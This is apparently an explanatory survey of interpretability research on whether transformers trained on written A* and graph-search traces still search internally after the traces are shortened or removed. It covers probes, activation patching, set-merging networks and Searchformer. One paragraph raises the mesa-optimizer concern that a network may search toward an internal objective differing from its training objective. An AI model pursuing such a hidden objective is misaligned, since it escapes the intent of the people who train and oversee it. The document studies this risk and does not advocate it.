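# Whether search persists inside a network after training on explicit search traces

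## The question and how it can be tested

In computer science, search means solving a problem by generating candidate states or routes, examining them, and keeping the one that leads to the goal. Researchers have trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to write out such a search as text before they answer, including the options tried, the dead ends, and the returns to an earlier point. This text is called a search trace. Several groups have then shortened the trace, removed it, or replaced it with hidden vectors, and in a number of cases the models still answered well. It is unclear what the network computes in these cases. It may run a search in its activations, the numbers that pass from one part of the network to the next. It may work out the answer in steps without weighing any alternatives, or it may have learned shortcuts that link surface features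 of a problem to its answer.

### One maze, solved by A*

A* (pronounced "A-star") is a search algorithm from 1968 that finds the shortest route between two points. *Beyond A** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-by-three maze to show how a run of A* is turned into text. The start is at column 0, row 2, and the goal is at column 1, row 0. Moves go up, down, left or right, and some cells are walls.

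A* keeps two sets of cells. The frontier contains cells it has generated but not yet examined, and the closed set contains cells it has examined. For each cell, A* records the number of moves from the start and an estimate of the number of moves left to the goal. In a maze the estimate is usually the Manhattan distance, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls. At each turn A* takes the frontier cell with the lowest sum of the two numbers, moves it to the closed set, and adds its open neighbours to the frontier. It stops when it takes the goal from the frontier. Because the estimate never exceeds the true distance, no unfinished route can be shorter at that point.

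Each time a cell enters the frontier, the run writes a line of text with the word "create", followed by the cell's column and row and then its two costs. When a cell enters the closed set, the line has the same format but starts with "close".

| Line in the trace | What A* does | Cost so far + estimate |
|---|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | puts the start on the frontier | 0 + 3 |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | examines the start | 0 + 3 |
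| create 0 1 c1 c2 | generates the start's only open neighbour | 1 + 2 |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | examines that neighbour | 1 + 2 |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | generates one way onward | 2 + 1 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | generates another way onward | 2 + 1 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | examines cell 0 0 | 2 + 1 |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | generates the goal | 3 + 0 |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | takes the goal off the frontier and stops | 3 + 0 |

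The plan follows these nine lines: 0 2, 0 1, 0 0, 1 0. A* added cell 1 1 to the frontier but never removed it. The cell borders the goal, so the route through it would have been just as short, and only a tie-breaking rule kept A* from taking it. In bigger mazes, A* examines many cells that lie on no good route, and the trace records all of them. According to Lehnert and colleagues, this makes the sequences ten to a hundred times longer.

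Now delete the nine lines. The plan is exactly the same, and nothing in it betrays that cell 1 1 was ever in play.

### Layers, passes and written tokens

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, numbers or pieces of words. Each token has a position in the sequence, and for each position the network computes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after the other. These vectors are the hidden states. A layer does two things to them. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at a mention of cell 0 1 can take up what an earlier part of the text had about the walls around it. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, write the hidden state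 after layer ℓ as a running total:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself, and each layer adds its two contributions to the running total, which is called the residual stream. An experimenter can read the residual stream at any layer, or replace a single contribution and let the rest of the computation proceed. Most of the tests described below use one of these two methods.

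At the top of the stack, the model turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and appends it to the text. The whole stack then runs again for the new position. Each run of the stack is called a pass.

The number of layers stays the same however hard the problem is. Within a pass, layer 5 can build on the output of layer 4, but nothing travels back down, so the stack sets a ceiling on how many operations can depend on one another. A written token lifts that ceiling. A result that reached the top of the stack comes in again at the bottom, and all the layers can start work on it afresh. A trace of a thousand tokens buys a thousand passes, and it also leaves a thousand notes to which attention can return. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, treat depth as the main bottleneck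 for reasoning without written steps. They cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer of constant depth cannot solve problems whose chain of dependent steps grows with the input. Graph connectivity, the question whether a route exists at all between points in a network, is one of their examples. (The proof leans on a conjecture in complexity theory that most specialists accept.)

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows how little a network needs to do internally when it can write a trace. The paper studies depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then backtracks to the last fork and tries another. For a graph of N nodes, it constructs a two-layer transformer that picks every next move of this search correctly. The transformer's size, measured as attention heads times vector width times numerical precision, grows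 roughly as N log N, whereas a single layer would need a size of order N². The two layers can look up the visited nodes and the way back to the last fork in the written trace. A model can therefore write out a flawless search while its weights contain little more than a rule for the next line, and without the trace that rule has no record of the search so far.

A network without a trace can, in principle, look more than a move or two ahead. In the same paper, Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k layers, for k of 3 or more, can implement a search policy with a look-ahead of 1 + 2^(k−3) moves. That makes 2 moves for three layers, 9 for six and 513 for twelve. The look-ahead can roughly double with each added layer because once a layer has, for every node, the set of nodes within r moves, the next layer can join those sets to reach nodes up to 2r moves away. This result shows that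 suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The paper's proof of learning covers only two-layer models on a specially arranged set of training examples.

A model that writes only the plan, without a trace, still gets one pass per plan token and can attend to the cells it has already written. The extra passes are of limited help because the plan format has no way to undo a move. In the small maze, once the model has written 0 1, it must immediately commit to 0 0 or 1 1, so any look-ahead has to happen in the passes up to that point. A model whose whole answer is one token has only the passes over the problem text, which run in parallel.

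A continuous thought is a middle option between writing out every step and writing nothing. It is a hidden state that the model feeds back in full as its next input, in place of a written token. When the model writes a token, it has to choose one option, such as cell 0 0 or cell 1 1. A continuous thought can in principle represent several cells at once, which is called superposition. Each continuous thought also gives the model another pass without leaving readable text, so the absence of text from these models doesn't imply a short computation.

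### What could be left inside

Suppose a harder maze has a fork where the left corridor runs straight towards the goal but stops at a wall after eight cells. The right corridor first leads away from the goal, then bends round to reach it. A model that once wrote traces now writes only the plan, and it correctly turns right at the fork.

The network may have done so by internal search. If so, its activations represent both corridors and contain some quantity that reflects where each one ends, and this quantity determines the next token. Such a search need not look like A*. Ma and Sojoudi's doubling computation examines cells in no particular order and has no frontier, but it can still find which options lead to the target and choose one of them. Failing to find A*'s frontier therefore doesn't rule out internal search.

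Stepwise computation derives intermediate values in order, without comparing alternatives. The clearest case is finding a path in a tree, a graph in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. The path from the root to a leaf can be found by starting at the leaf and looking up each node's parent until reaching the root, without considering any wrong branches. A network that solves trees perfectly may therefore never have needed to search. Ma and Sojoudi make a related criticism of earlier theory. They argue that a tree has at most one path between two nodes, which largely removes the need for search, whereas graphs with cycles and dead ends require remembering visited nodes and backtracking.

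A direct heuristic maps features of the problem to the answer, with no intermediate steps and no comparison of candidates. "Turn towards the goal" is one, and in this maze it would have sent the model left. "Turn right when the left corridor is straight" would have worked, for as long as the training mazes happened to have that property. (In writing on A* the word heuristic also names the estimate of the cost to go, which is one ingredient of a search. A direct heuristic is an estimate that decides alone.)

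The three possibilities lead to different expectations.

| | Internal search | Stepwise computation | Direct heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | cells on the rejected branch are readable before the choice, with a value for each branch | cells along one line are readable, later ones in later layers | features such as the direction of the goal are readable, intermediate cells are not |
| Interventions | raising the value of the rejected branch sends the plan down it | replacing an intermediate cell changes everything derived from it | changing a feature shifts the answer, and there is no intermediate cell to replace |
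| Harder problems | accuracy falls as branches multiply or as the goal moves beyond the look-ahead | accuracy falls with the length of the chain, side branches matter little | accuracy falls wherever the cue misleads, on short routes too |
| Unfamiliar problems | accuracy holds on new layouts of a similar size | accuracy holds as long as the same rule yields the next step | accuracy drops once cue and answer come apart |

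These are tendencies, and real networks can show a mix of them. A network might use a shortcut on easy mazes and compare branches on hard ones, or it might search only two moves ahead and rely on a learned estimate beyond that.

The distinction matters because of a long-standing worry in AI safety that a trained network could be a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it searches over options for those that score well on an objective it represents. That objective may differ from the one its training rewarded. Of the three possibilities, only internal search would meet the search requirement in this definition, and a network trained on explicit search traces is about as promising a place as any to look for it. Finding search there would not show what objective, if any, the network represents.

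### Why accuracy cannot settle it

A correct plan doesn't show that a network searched, as the three-by-three maze illustrates. The rule "move to any open cell nearer the goal" leads from 0 2 to 0 1, then to 0 0 or 1 1, then to the goal. This plan is optimal, but the rule involves no search. A network that compared the two routes could write the same cells. If the rule also solves 95 of every 100 test mazes optimally, a model that scores 95 per cent without writing a trace may not be searching at all. A perfect score would rule out that rule, but it could come from either a stepwise computation or a subtler cue that happens to hold throughout the test set.

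This has happened with real models. Pan and colleagues describe 2025 work by Lin and others in which models doing arithmetic without written steps had learned to treat the operations as if their order did not matter, though it does for subtraction, for example. The shortcut worked on problems that followed a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the order of the premises.

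Shuffling the premises is an off-distribution test, which uses problems that differ from the training problems in some chosen respect. The most useful tests of this kind are those where the candidate explanations predict different results. Mazes with a long dead end pointing at the goal can expose a model that just moves nearer to the goal at each step. Adding side branches without changing the length of the route should hurt an internal search more than a stepwise computation, while lengthening a corridor without forks should hurt the stepwise computation more.

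Success on such tests is more informative than failure. A model trained only on mazes with up to ten columns has not learned to use the token for column eleven, so it may fail on a larger maze for that reason alone, even if its search is sound. A careful experiment therefore changes the structure of the problem while keeping the same vocabulary.

### Reading the hidden states

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. The simplest probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant. To look for a frontier, an experimenter would record hidden states on thousands of mazes, label every cell as on or off the frontier of a reference search, train the probe to predict those labels, and test it on mazes not used in training.

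In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) used a linear probe to reconstruct an entire maze from the residual stream at a single token, so the network had gathered the map in one place. This doesn't show that the network searches, because all three explanations are compatible with such a map. Even a crude rule for turning corners requires information about where the walls are.

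The well-known weakness of probing is that it can find information that plays no part in the network's answer. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that probes pick up features a model does not use for its task, and Barez and colleagues describe such information as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing. This is a particular risk for networks trained to write search traces, because they had to produce cost numbers and frontier cells as next tokens. The same weights may still compute these internally after the trace is removed, even if the plan no longer depends on them.

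A powerful probe may also compute what it is supposed to detect. If a hidden state contains the whole map, a probe with several layers could solve the maze from that map and report the frontier accurately, even though the network never computed one. Barez and colleagues therefore advise using simple probes and comparing them with a baseline. One baseline is Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which the experimenter assigns labels at random and trains the same kind of probe on them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If selectivity is low, the probe's success is weak evidence about the network. Another baseline is the probe's accuracy on random representations. A probe's failure to find information does not prove that the information is absent, because the network may encode it in a form that the probe cannot read.

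When a model writes out a plan, the cells of the chosen route are part of its answer. Decoding those cells from the network's activations before the model writes them therefore shows only that it computed the answer ahead of time. Evidence that the model compared routes has to come from the cells it did not choose.

### Intervening on them

To find out whether the network uses what a probe reads, one has to change it. In activation patching the experimenter runs the network on a problem x, replaces the activations of some components S with values from elsewhere, usually from a run on a different problem, and measures the effect on the output:

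$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

Here f is the network, h̃ is the set of substituted activations, and M is a score such as the model's preference for "left" over "right". For example, two mazes might differ in one wall, so that left is correct in maze A and right is correct in maze B. The experimenter copies a hidden state from the run on B into the run on A. If the model then turns right in maze A, that hidden state carried something the decision depends on.

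Copying the whole final hidden state also copies the answer, however the network produced it, so a patch must be narrower to distinguish internal search from the alternatives. If the network is searching, changing only the value attached to the rejected corridor should make it take that corridor. A stepwise network should continue from the replacement when one intermediate cell is replaced.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) gives an example of narrow interventions. The study used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a few active components at a time, to find features that each represent a single connection between maze cells. Adding a connection to the network's map by switching on its feature was consistently more effective than removing one by setting its feature to zero. This is evidence that the network uses its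 map, and a reason for some caution in interpreting deletions that have no effect.

Deleting activations is called ablation. The experimenter sets a component to zero or to its average value and observes what breaks. A finer version, amnesic probing, removes only the direction w that a probe has found:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

If the plans get worse without that direction, this suggests that the network was relying on it. However, any sufficiently large ablation damages a network, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each ablation with the removal of random components of matched size. The network may also have the same information in a second place, in which case its behaviour stays the same even though it was using the deleted copy. According to Barez and colleagues, the set of components held responsible for a behaviour is rarely small, necessary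 and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in that behaviour.

### Matched controls

Even strong evidence of internal search would not show that training on traces caused it, since the model might have learned to search from the task alone. The natural matched control is a solution-only model, which has the same architecture, learns from the same problems and answers, and takes the same tests, but never sees a trace. Lehnert and colleagues trained such models alongside ones that write out A* traces. Their comparison measures how much a trace helps while the model is writing it. Testing for persistence requires comparing the solution-only model with a model that learned from traces but now answers without them. If a probe finds rejected branches in both models, and patching affects both in the same way, the result is no evidence that the traces caused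 the search.

A model trained on traces is hard to match with one trained only on solutions. Traces make the sequences ten to a hundred times longer, so the trace-trained model processes far more tokens per maze, and this additional training might improve its representation of the maze without teaching it to search. A stricter control would write filler as long as the traces. Accuracy is another confounder, because if the solution-only model solves fewer mazes, its hidden states will differ for that reason too. A fair comparison therefore uses problems that both models solve, or versions of the two models with equal accuracy.

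## A transformer that learned graph search without traces

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graph problems whose answer is a single token, then analyzed how the networks find it. These models are solution-only in the strictest sense, since they have no room to write out a search. What they learn without search traces is a useful baseline for studying what traces leave behind in a network.

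### The task and the training graphs

Each problem consists of a directed graph, a start vertex and a goal vertex. Vertices are the points of the graph, and a directed edge such as 4 → 1 leads from 4 to 1 but not back. The input lists the edges in random order. The graphs have no cycles, and at least one path leads from the start to the goal. The network must output the next vertex on such a path after a single pass over the input.

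Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by the lookahead, the number of steps one has to search before the right exit from the start is certain. If P is the path to the goal, and the Sᵢ are paths out of the start that share no other vertex with P, then

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}$$

The formula takes a minimum because a search can confirm the right path either by following it to the goal or by following every wrong path to its end. If the goal is eight edges away and the only other branch ends after two, the lookahead is 2.

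In random graphs the lookahead is almost always 1 or 2, and almost never above 6. A network trained on such graphs stayed unreliable at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some examples. The researchers therefore built what they call balanced graphs. They connect the start to the goal with a chain of L edges and attach other branches, each at least as long, to the start. With nothing else added, the start would be identifiable as the only vertex without an incoming edge. To remove such clues, they add a chain that leads into the start, add extra vertices with random connections, and shuffle the labels. All values of L occur equally often.

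A network with six layers and one attention head per layer, trained on 883 million balanced examples of up to 41 vertices, solved new problems almost perfectly on balanced, random and star-shaped graphs. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not larger ones.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer an explanation of why the data matter so much. They study the task of deciding which nodes of an undirected graph are connected, and prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle distances up to 3^L steps and, with nonnegative weights, no more. If many connected pairs in the training data are further apart than that, training strengthens the shortcut of classifying two nodes as connected when both have many edges. An ordinary two-layer transformer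 was nearly perfect on new random graphs of 20 nodes but solved almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even though no path in them exceeds nine (3^2) steps. The same architecture solved the chains when it was trained without the graphs that exceeded the distance limit.

Whether a transformer learns to search also depends on the form of the answer. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) studies star-shaped graphs in which D arms lead away from the start and the goal is at the end of one of them. Language models that had to write out the whole arm did no better than chance (1 in D). Only the first vertex of the arm requires search. During training, the model sees the correct beginning of the arm while it predicts the rest, so it can find every later vertex by looking up the one edge that leads on, and this shortcut absorbs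 the training signal. Frydenlund found changes to the training that make the task solvable. Saparov and colleagues ask only for the vertex that requires search. The usual controls for trace-trained models are solution-only models that write whole plans, and this shortcut alone may put them at a disadvantage.

### From attention weights to an algorithm

Saparov and colleagues work backward from the last layer to see what the network does on a given problem. In that layer, they set each attention weight at the final position to zero, or raise it to the largest value in its row, and mark it as important if the score of the chosen answer drops by more than a threshold. They repeat this in the earlier layers, where a weight also counts as important if it feeds one they have already marked.

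Next they test what each important attention weight depends on. They replace one vertex label in the input with a label that occurs nowhere in the problem, or erase the marking of one position, and check whether the match between the two positions weakens. If replacing vertex 5 weakens the match, the hidden state at one of these positions carries information about vertex 5, and the attention head uses that information.

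Finally, they assemble the pieces from the bottom up. Each position starts with only its own token. They keep an attention step only if earlier steps could have supplied the information it needs and its result eventually reaches the output. The remaining steps form a computation graph for that one problem.

The researchers did this for 2,000 unseen problems, 100 at each lookahead. They hypothesized that the network merges sets of reachable vertices, and they counted a problem as explained if an unbroken chain of such merges carried all of the path's vertices to the output. Almost all problems were explained in the trained networks. The method did not find the algorithm in an untrained network of the same design.

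This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it concerns information that the attention heads demonstrably use. But the analysis discards attention steps that fit neither merging nor a related kind of copying, so the network may also be doing something else, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not try the narrowest intervention, which would be to add the goal to the set of a dead-end branch and see whether the network takes that branch.

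### Eight edges in four layers

Under the hypothesis, each vertex's position holds a set of vertices reachable from it. In every layer, attention picks a vertex at the edge of that set and copies the set stored there. An example is the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → … → 9, with the start at 1 and the goal at 9.

| Layer | Vertex 1 copies from | Set at vertex 1 afterwards | Reach in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (input) | – | {1} | 0 |
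| 1 | vertex 2, which holds {2} | {1, 2} | 1 |
| 2 | vertex 2, which holds {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | 2 |
| 3 | vertex 3, which holds {3, 4, 5} | {1, …, 5} | 4 |
| 4 | vertex 5, which holds {5, …, 9} | {1, …, 9} | 8 |

The last merge works because vertex 1 was collecting everything up to vertex 5 while vertex 5 was collecting everything up to vertex 9. After ℓ layers the reach is 2^(ℓ−1) steps, or 32 steps after six layers. A computation that moved one edge per layer would reach 6 steps in the same number of layers.

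Suppose a second path also leaves the start, 1 → 10 → 11 → … → 17, and ends at 17. The set at vertex 10 grows just as fast as the set at vertex 2, but it never contains the goal, 9. The last step is to choose the neighbour of the start whose set does contain the goal, which is vertex 2.

Unlike the scheme in the table, the trained networks often merge smaller sets than the largest ones available. Saparov and colleagues point out that training gave the networks no reason to merge larger ones, since six layers are more than they need for these graphs. This would also explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 stopped at 14 rather than at a power of two. The direction also varies. In one network, each position collected the vertices that lead *to* it, taking from one step back in layers 1 and 2, two steps back in layer 3 and four steps back in layer 4. This is the mirror image of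 the table. A second network seemed to work backwards in some layers and forwards in others.

### Larger graphs and written search

The success did not carry over to larger graphs. For each graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks with eight layers and a fixed width, differing only in their random starting weights. Fewer networks mastered the training data within 236 million examples as the graphs grew, until hardly any did. More parameters didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, bigger networks reached a first plateau sooner, but the time they took to get past it had no visible relation to their size. A lack of depth is an unlikely cause, because a graph of 31 vertices has no path longer than 30 edges, and six layers of doubling would cover that. These were all small networks trained only on graphs, and the researchers leave open whether much larger ones would do better.

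The researchers also trained the network to write out its search step by step. It received the graph and the vertices visited so far, and had to predict the next move of a depth-first search. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tried. This is expected, because the trace stores information the network would otherwise have to keep track of internally. But learning got harder as the graphs grew, and bigger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

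In another format, the network first chose a visited vertex that still had an unvisited child, then named the child. It did well at the first step but poorly at the second on large graphs. Naming an unvisited child requires no look-ahead, which suggests that part of the difficulty is picking the right edge out of a long list. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction can do this lookup, and training found suitable weights for it in their experiments, but they set the first layer by hand and trained only the second.

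Saparov and colleagues suggest a curriculum, in which training moves from easy problems to hard ones. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related proof that a transformer trained on trees of depth one and then depth two can carry out depth-first search on much deeper trees. The transformer can't see the tree in advance, however, so it searches by making moves, not within a single forward pass. Neither group tested whether the trained network could still find the goal without the written search.

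### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) analysed the internals of a network of similar size, with six layers and one attention head per layer. It was trained on 150,000 binary trees, each with 16 nodes, to write the path from the root to a given leaf. It then wrote the exact path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

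The network searches backwards from the goal. The first layer stores each edge at the position of its lower node and copies the goal to the final position. Every later layer looks up the parent of the node the network has reached, so the network climbs one level per layer, five levels in all. It finds the next step at the root's end of the chain. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of the head in layer ℓ with its output on a different tree that had the same node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance.

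For longer paths, the network also uses positions whose own content is no longer useful, such as commas. At these positions it climbs the tree from other nodes in parallel, and it later joins these partial paths to the main one. Replacing the content of these positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges, but a marked effect on paths of more than five. A fallback rule in the last two layers favours children of the current node that are not leaves. This rule is a guess, but it works well on long paths, where the trees in this set-up branch less.

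The main mechanism here is the stepwise computation that suffices for any tree, with a direct heuristic behind it. That makes the network a useful contrast: the evidence for its algorithm is at least as strong as the evidence for set-merging, and most of what it shows is not search. (The analysis covers one network, and only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards.)

### Is merging sets a search?

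The abstract of the paper's 2024 preprint describes transformers as performing search at every vertex in parallel. The version published at ICLR 2025 uses safer wording, describing them as computing, for each vertex, the set of vertices reachable from it.

Set-merging differs from A* and depth-first search, in which the result of examining one state influences which state comes next. The network doesn't try individual routes, so it never has to backtrack. Ye and colleagues describe the same kind of computation as taking powers of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of which nodes share an edge, and few people would call multiplying matrices a search. The network also doesn't need a score, because it only checks whether a set contains the goal. That check doesn't distinguish a short route from a long one, as Ma and Sojoudi point out about their own look-ahead construction, which takes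 the first child that passes the test even if another is closer. Their depth-first network is much more like a search in the ordinary sense. One head gives a high score to unvisited children and another gives a lower score to the parent, so the network turns back exactly when a branch has run out, but it needs the written trace to do this.

Set-merging still has the parts of an internal search. The candidates are the exits from the start, and the network evaluates each one, crudely, by whether its set contains the goal. That evaluation determines the answer. The dead-end branch is present in the activations, and the network rejects it because of where it leads. A network that ranks options by how close they look to the goal doesn't check where they lead. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such ranking in two-layer models that predict shortest paths on graphs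 of up to ten nodes. The models' internal representation resembled coordinates computed from the whole graph, and the researchers derived from it a method that greedily picks the next node by its position in that space. The method gives the options graded scores but follows none of them to its end.

So set-merging meets the minimal definition, as an exhaustive evaluation with a yes-or-no result. It lacks the selectivity that makes search useful when there are too many states to cover. It also depends on every vertex already having a place in the input where the network can store a set. A number puzzle or a chess position doesn't come with its future states written out, so a network that looks ahead has to produce them itself and would need some other way to keep track of them.

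## Searchformer: training on A* traces and then shortening them

Saparov and colleagues' networks had to discover a search method by themselves, whereas Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained transformers to write out complete A* runs. They then trained the transformers further to write shorter ones. The final model, Searchformer, writes traces about a quarter shorter than A*'s own and finds optimal plans at least as often as it did before the further training. It may now do the omitted steps internally, or those steps may have been unnecessary.

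### Learning to write A*

The models are encoder-decoder transformers: one stack of layers reads the puzzle and a second writes the response. Each model is trained from random weights on only one kind of puzzle. The models trained on traces learn to write "create" and "close" lines, as shown earlier for the three-by-three maze, and then the plan.

Besides mazes, Lehnert and colleagues used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their version has a 7-by-7 grid with two boxes, two docks and two extra wall cells. A state consists of the positions of the worker and both boxes. A* estimates the remaining cost by adding up the Manhattan distances from each box to its nearest dock. Some of the resulting sequences had almost 100,000 tokens, but memory limits led the team to keep only those of up to 10,000, so the dataset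 leaves out the puzzles that required the most search.

A* often finds several states on the frontier with the same lowest sum of costs. If it always breaks these ties by the same rule, each puzzle has exactly one trace. Models trained on such traces for mazes reproduced the trace exactly for more than 90 per cent of the test mazes, although the traces were often thousands of tokens long. Shortening the traces requires several to choose from for each puzzle, so the team made a second version of A* that breaks ties at random and generates neighbouring states in random order. Each run still follows the rules of A*, but some runs reach the goal sooner than others. A model trained on these runs writes a different trace each time it is sampled.

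### Three rounds of shortening

Lehnert and colleagues call the next stage search dynamics bootstrapping. It starts from the model with 45 million parameters (learned weights) that already writes A* traces for Sokoban, and one round works as follows:

1. For every training puzzle, the model writes 32 responses.
2. A program discards the responses that don't end in an optimal plan and picks the shortest of the rest, counted in tokens.
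3. If this response is shorter than the one in the training set, it takes its place. Otherwise the old response stays.
4. The model trains for another 10,000 steps on the new set. (The original training took 80,000.)

The team ran three rounds, each starting from the model produced in the previous round. The program checks the plan and the length, but not whether the trace is a legal run of A*. A trace can therefore enter the training set even if it skips a state that A* would have examined or closes a state it never created.

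### Results on 200 Sokoban puzzles

Lehnert and colleagues tested each model on 200 new puzzles. They sampled 64 responses for each puzzle and counted the puzzle as optimally solved if at least one response contained an optimal plan. The errors in the table are standard errors over repeated training runs.

| Model | Parameters | Solved (%) | Solved optimally (%) | A* trace length ÷ model's trace length |
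|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 45M | 90.3 ± 1.0 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | – |
| With traces | 45M | 92.5 ± 1.0 | 90.8 ± 1.6 | 0.919 |
| Searchformer, round 1 | 45M | 95.5 ± 1.0 | 93.5 ± 1.0 | 1.062 |
| Searchformer, round 2 | 45M | 96.0 ± 0.5 | 93.4 ± 0.6 | 1.181 |
| Searchformer, round 3 | 45M | 95.5 ± 0.8 | 93.7 ± 1.6 | 1.343 |
| Solution-only | 175M | 95.7 ± 0.2 | 90.0 ± 0.8 | – |
| With traces | 175M | 95.2 ± 0.9 | 93.2 ± 1.0 | 0.933 |
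| Solution-only | 757M | 96.5 ± 0.1 | 92.2 ± 1.2 | – |

The ratio in the last column covers optimally solved puzzles and uses the shortest of the model's traces for each. Comparing average lengths instead, the final Searchformer's traces are 26.8 per cent shorter than A*'s. (The paper gives the size of the largest model as both 757 and 747 million parameters.)

Searchformer's lead over the largest solution-only model is 1.5 percentage points, or three puzzles out of 200. This is weak evidence, because the lead is smaller than the 2.0-point uncertainty from combining the two stated errors (the square root of 1.6² + 1.2²). The larger model is a point ahead on the looser measure of solving a puzzle at all. The data therefore support rough parity between Searchformer and a solution-only model with 17 times as many parameters, which is still a notable result.

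The comparison is more reliable at 45 million parameters, where Searchformer beats the solution-only model by 6.9 points, about four times the combined error. Writing ordinary A* traces accounts for 4.0 of these points, and the remaining 2.9 (±2.3) came with bootstrapping. These errors measure variation between training runs. A different set of 200 puzzles would shift the percentages by a further point or two, though probably in the same direction for all models.

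Accuracy rose in the first of the three rounds and then stayed flat, while the traces kept getting shorter. The later shortening therefore had no visible effect on accuracy. Even the first-round gain may have little to do with trace length, because the model also received more training on its own successful responses. Training a model for 10,000 more steps on randomly chosen optimal responses would have shown how much of the gain came from this extra training, but the paper reports no such control.

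### Mazes with little training data

The advantage of traces is larger on mazes, especially when training examples are scarce. The solution-only models became much less accurate with 100,000 training mazes or fewer, and their accuracy also dropped quickly on larger mazes. The models trained on traces stayed accurate in both cases. The smallest of them, with 15 million parameters, did better than a solution-only model with 175 million. Given enough varied training data, the solution-only models caught up with the weakest of the models trained on traces.

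Lehnert and colleagues attribute this to the computation a model can do while it writes. A solution-only model has to link the maze directly to the plan, and many of the links it finds in a small training set are accidental. The training schedule fits this explanation. All maze models trained for 400,000 steps on 16 sequences at a time, so in a training set of 100,000 mazes, each maze came up 64 times, which gave the model ample opportunity to memorize a plan of a few dozen cells. An A* trace is harder to memorize, and its lines follow from a rule that is the same in every maze.

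The models trained on traces still wrote them out in all these tests. Even after three rounds of shortening, Searchformer's traces are about three quarters as long as A*'s.

### What a shorter trace could mean

The first possibility is that the model gets better at choosing which state to examine next. Suppose two states tie for the lowest sum, but a box is stuck in one of them. A* with random tie-breaking examines the bad state first half the time, so a model that reliably picks the good one writes a shorter trace. Bootstrapping reinforces this, since the shortest of 32 runs tends to be one in which the ties broke luckily. To pick the good state reliably on new puzzles, the model needs information that the two costs don't contain. It could get this from a learned cue, such as a box in a corner, or from looking a few moves ahead in its activations.

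Better tie-breaking can shorten an A* run only by skipping states whose sum equals the length of the best plan. The goal has that same sum, so A* examines every frontier state with a lower sum first. If Searchformer's traces are shorter than those of A* with the best possible tie-breaking, they must leave out states that A* has to examine.

The second possibility is that the model still evaluates those states but no longer writes them down. It might follow a short branch to its end within a single forward pass and write out only the branches too long for that. Internal search in the full sense would then have replaced part of the written search.

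A third explanation is that the model simply omits tokens that never mattered. For example, the trace for the three-by-three maze would be shorter without the line that creates cell 1 1, but the search would be the same. Lehnert and colleagues counted only tokens. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training* (2026), a study of language models doing logical deduction, separately counts pushes, which correspond to "create" lines and track the length of the text, and pops, which correspond to "close" lines and are what A* keeps low.

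The Searchformer data rule out some simpler explanations. The traces got shorter on hard puzzles as well as easy ones, so the model didn't merely specialize in puzzles that need little search. Accuracy didn't drop, so the final model doesn't depend on the tokens it leaves out. Under 5 per cent of responses ended in a plan that was correct but longer than necessary. Their traces were longer than A*'s, which suggests that the shortening works when the search is going well.

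The shorter traces could reflect better choices, unwritten steps or omitted tokens, and the data can't distinguish these because the scoring ignores what the traces contain. Counting the "close" lines and checking them against the rules of A* would help to tell them apart. Lehnert and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Searchformer has found a more efficient way to search, and Cohen and colleagues later described the result as "smaller search trees". In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) object to treating shorter text as evidence of a better algorithm. They point out that A* is already provably optimal for graph search, which makes the claim of greater efficiency questionable if taken literally.

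### Traces from the wrong maze

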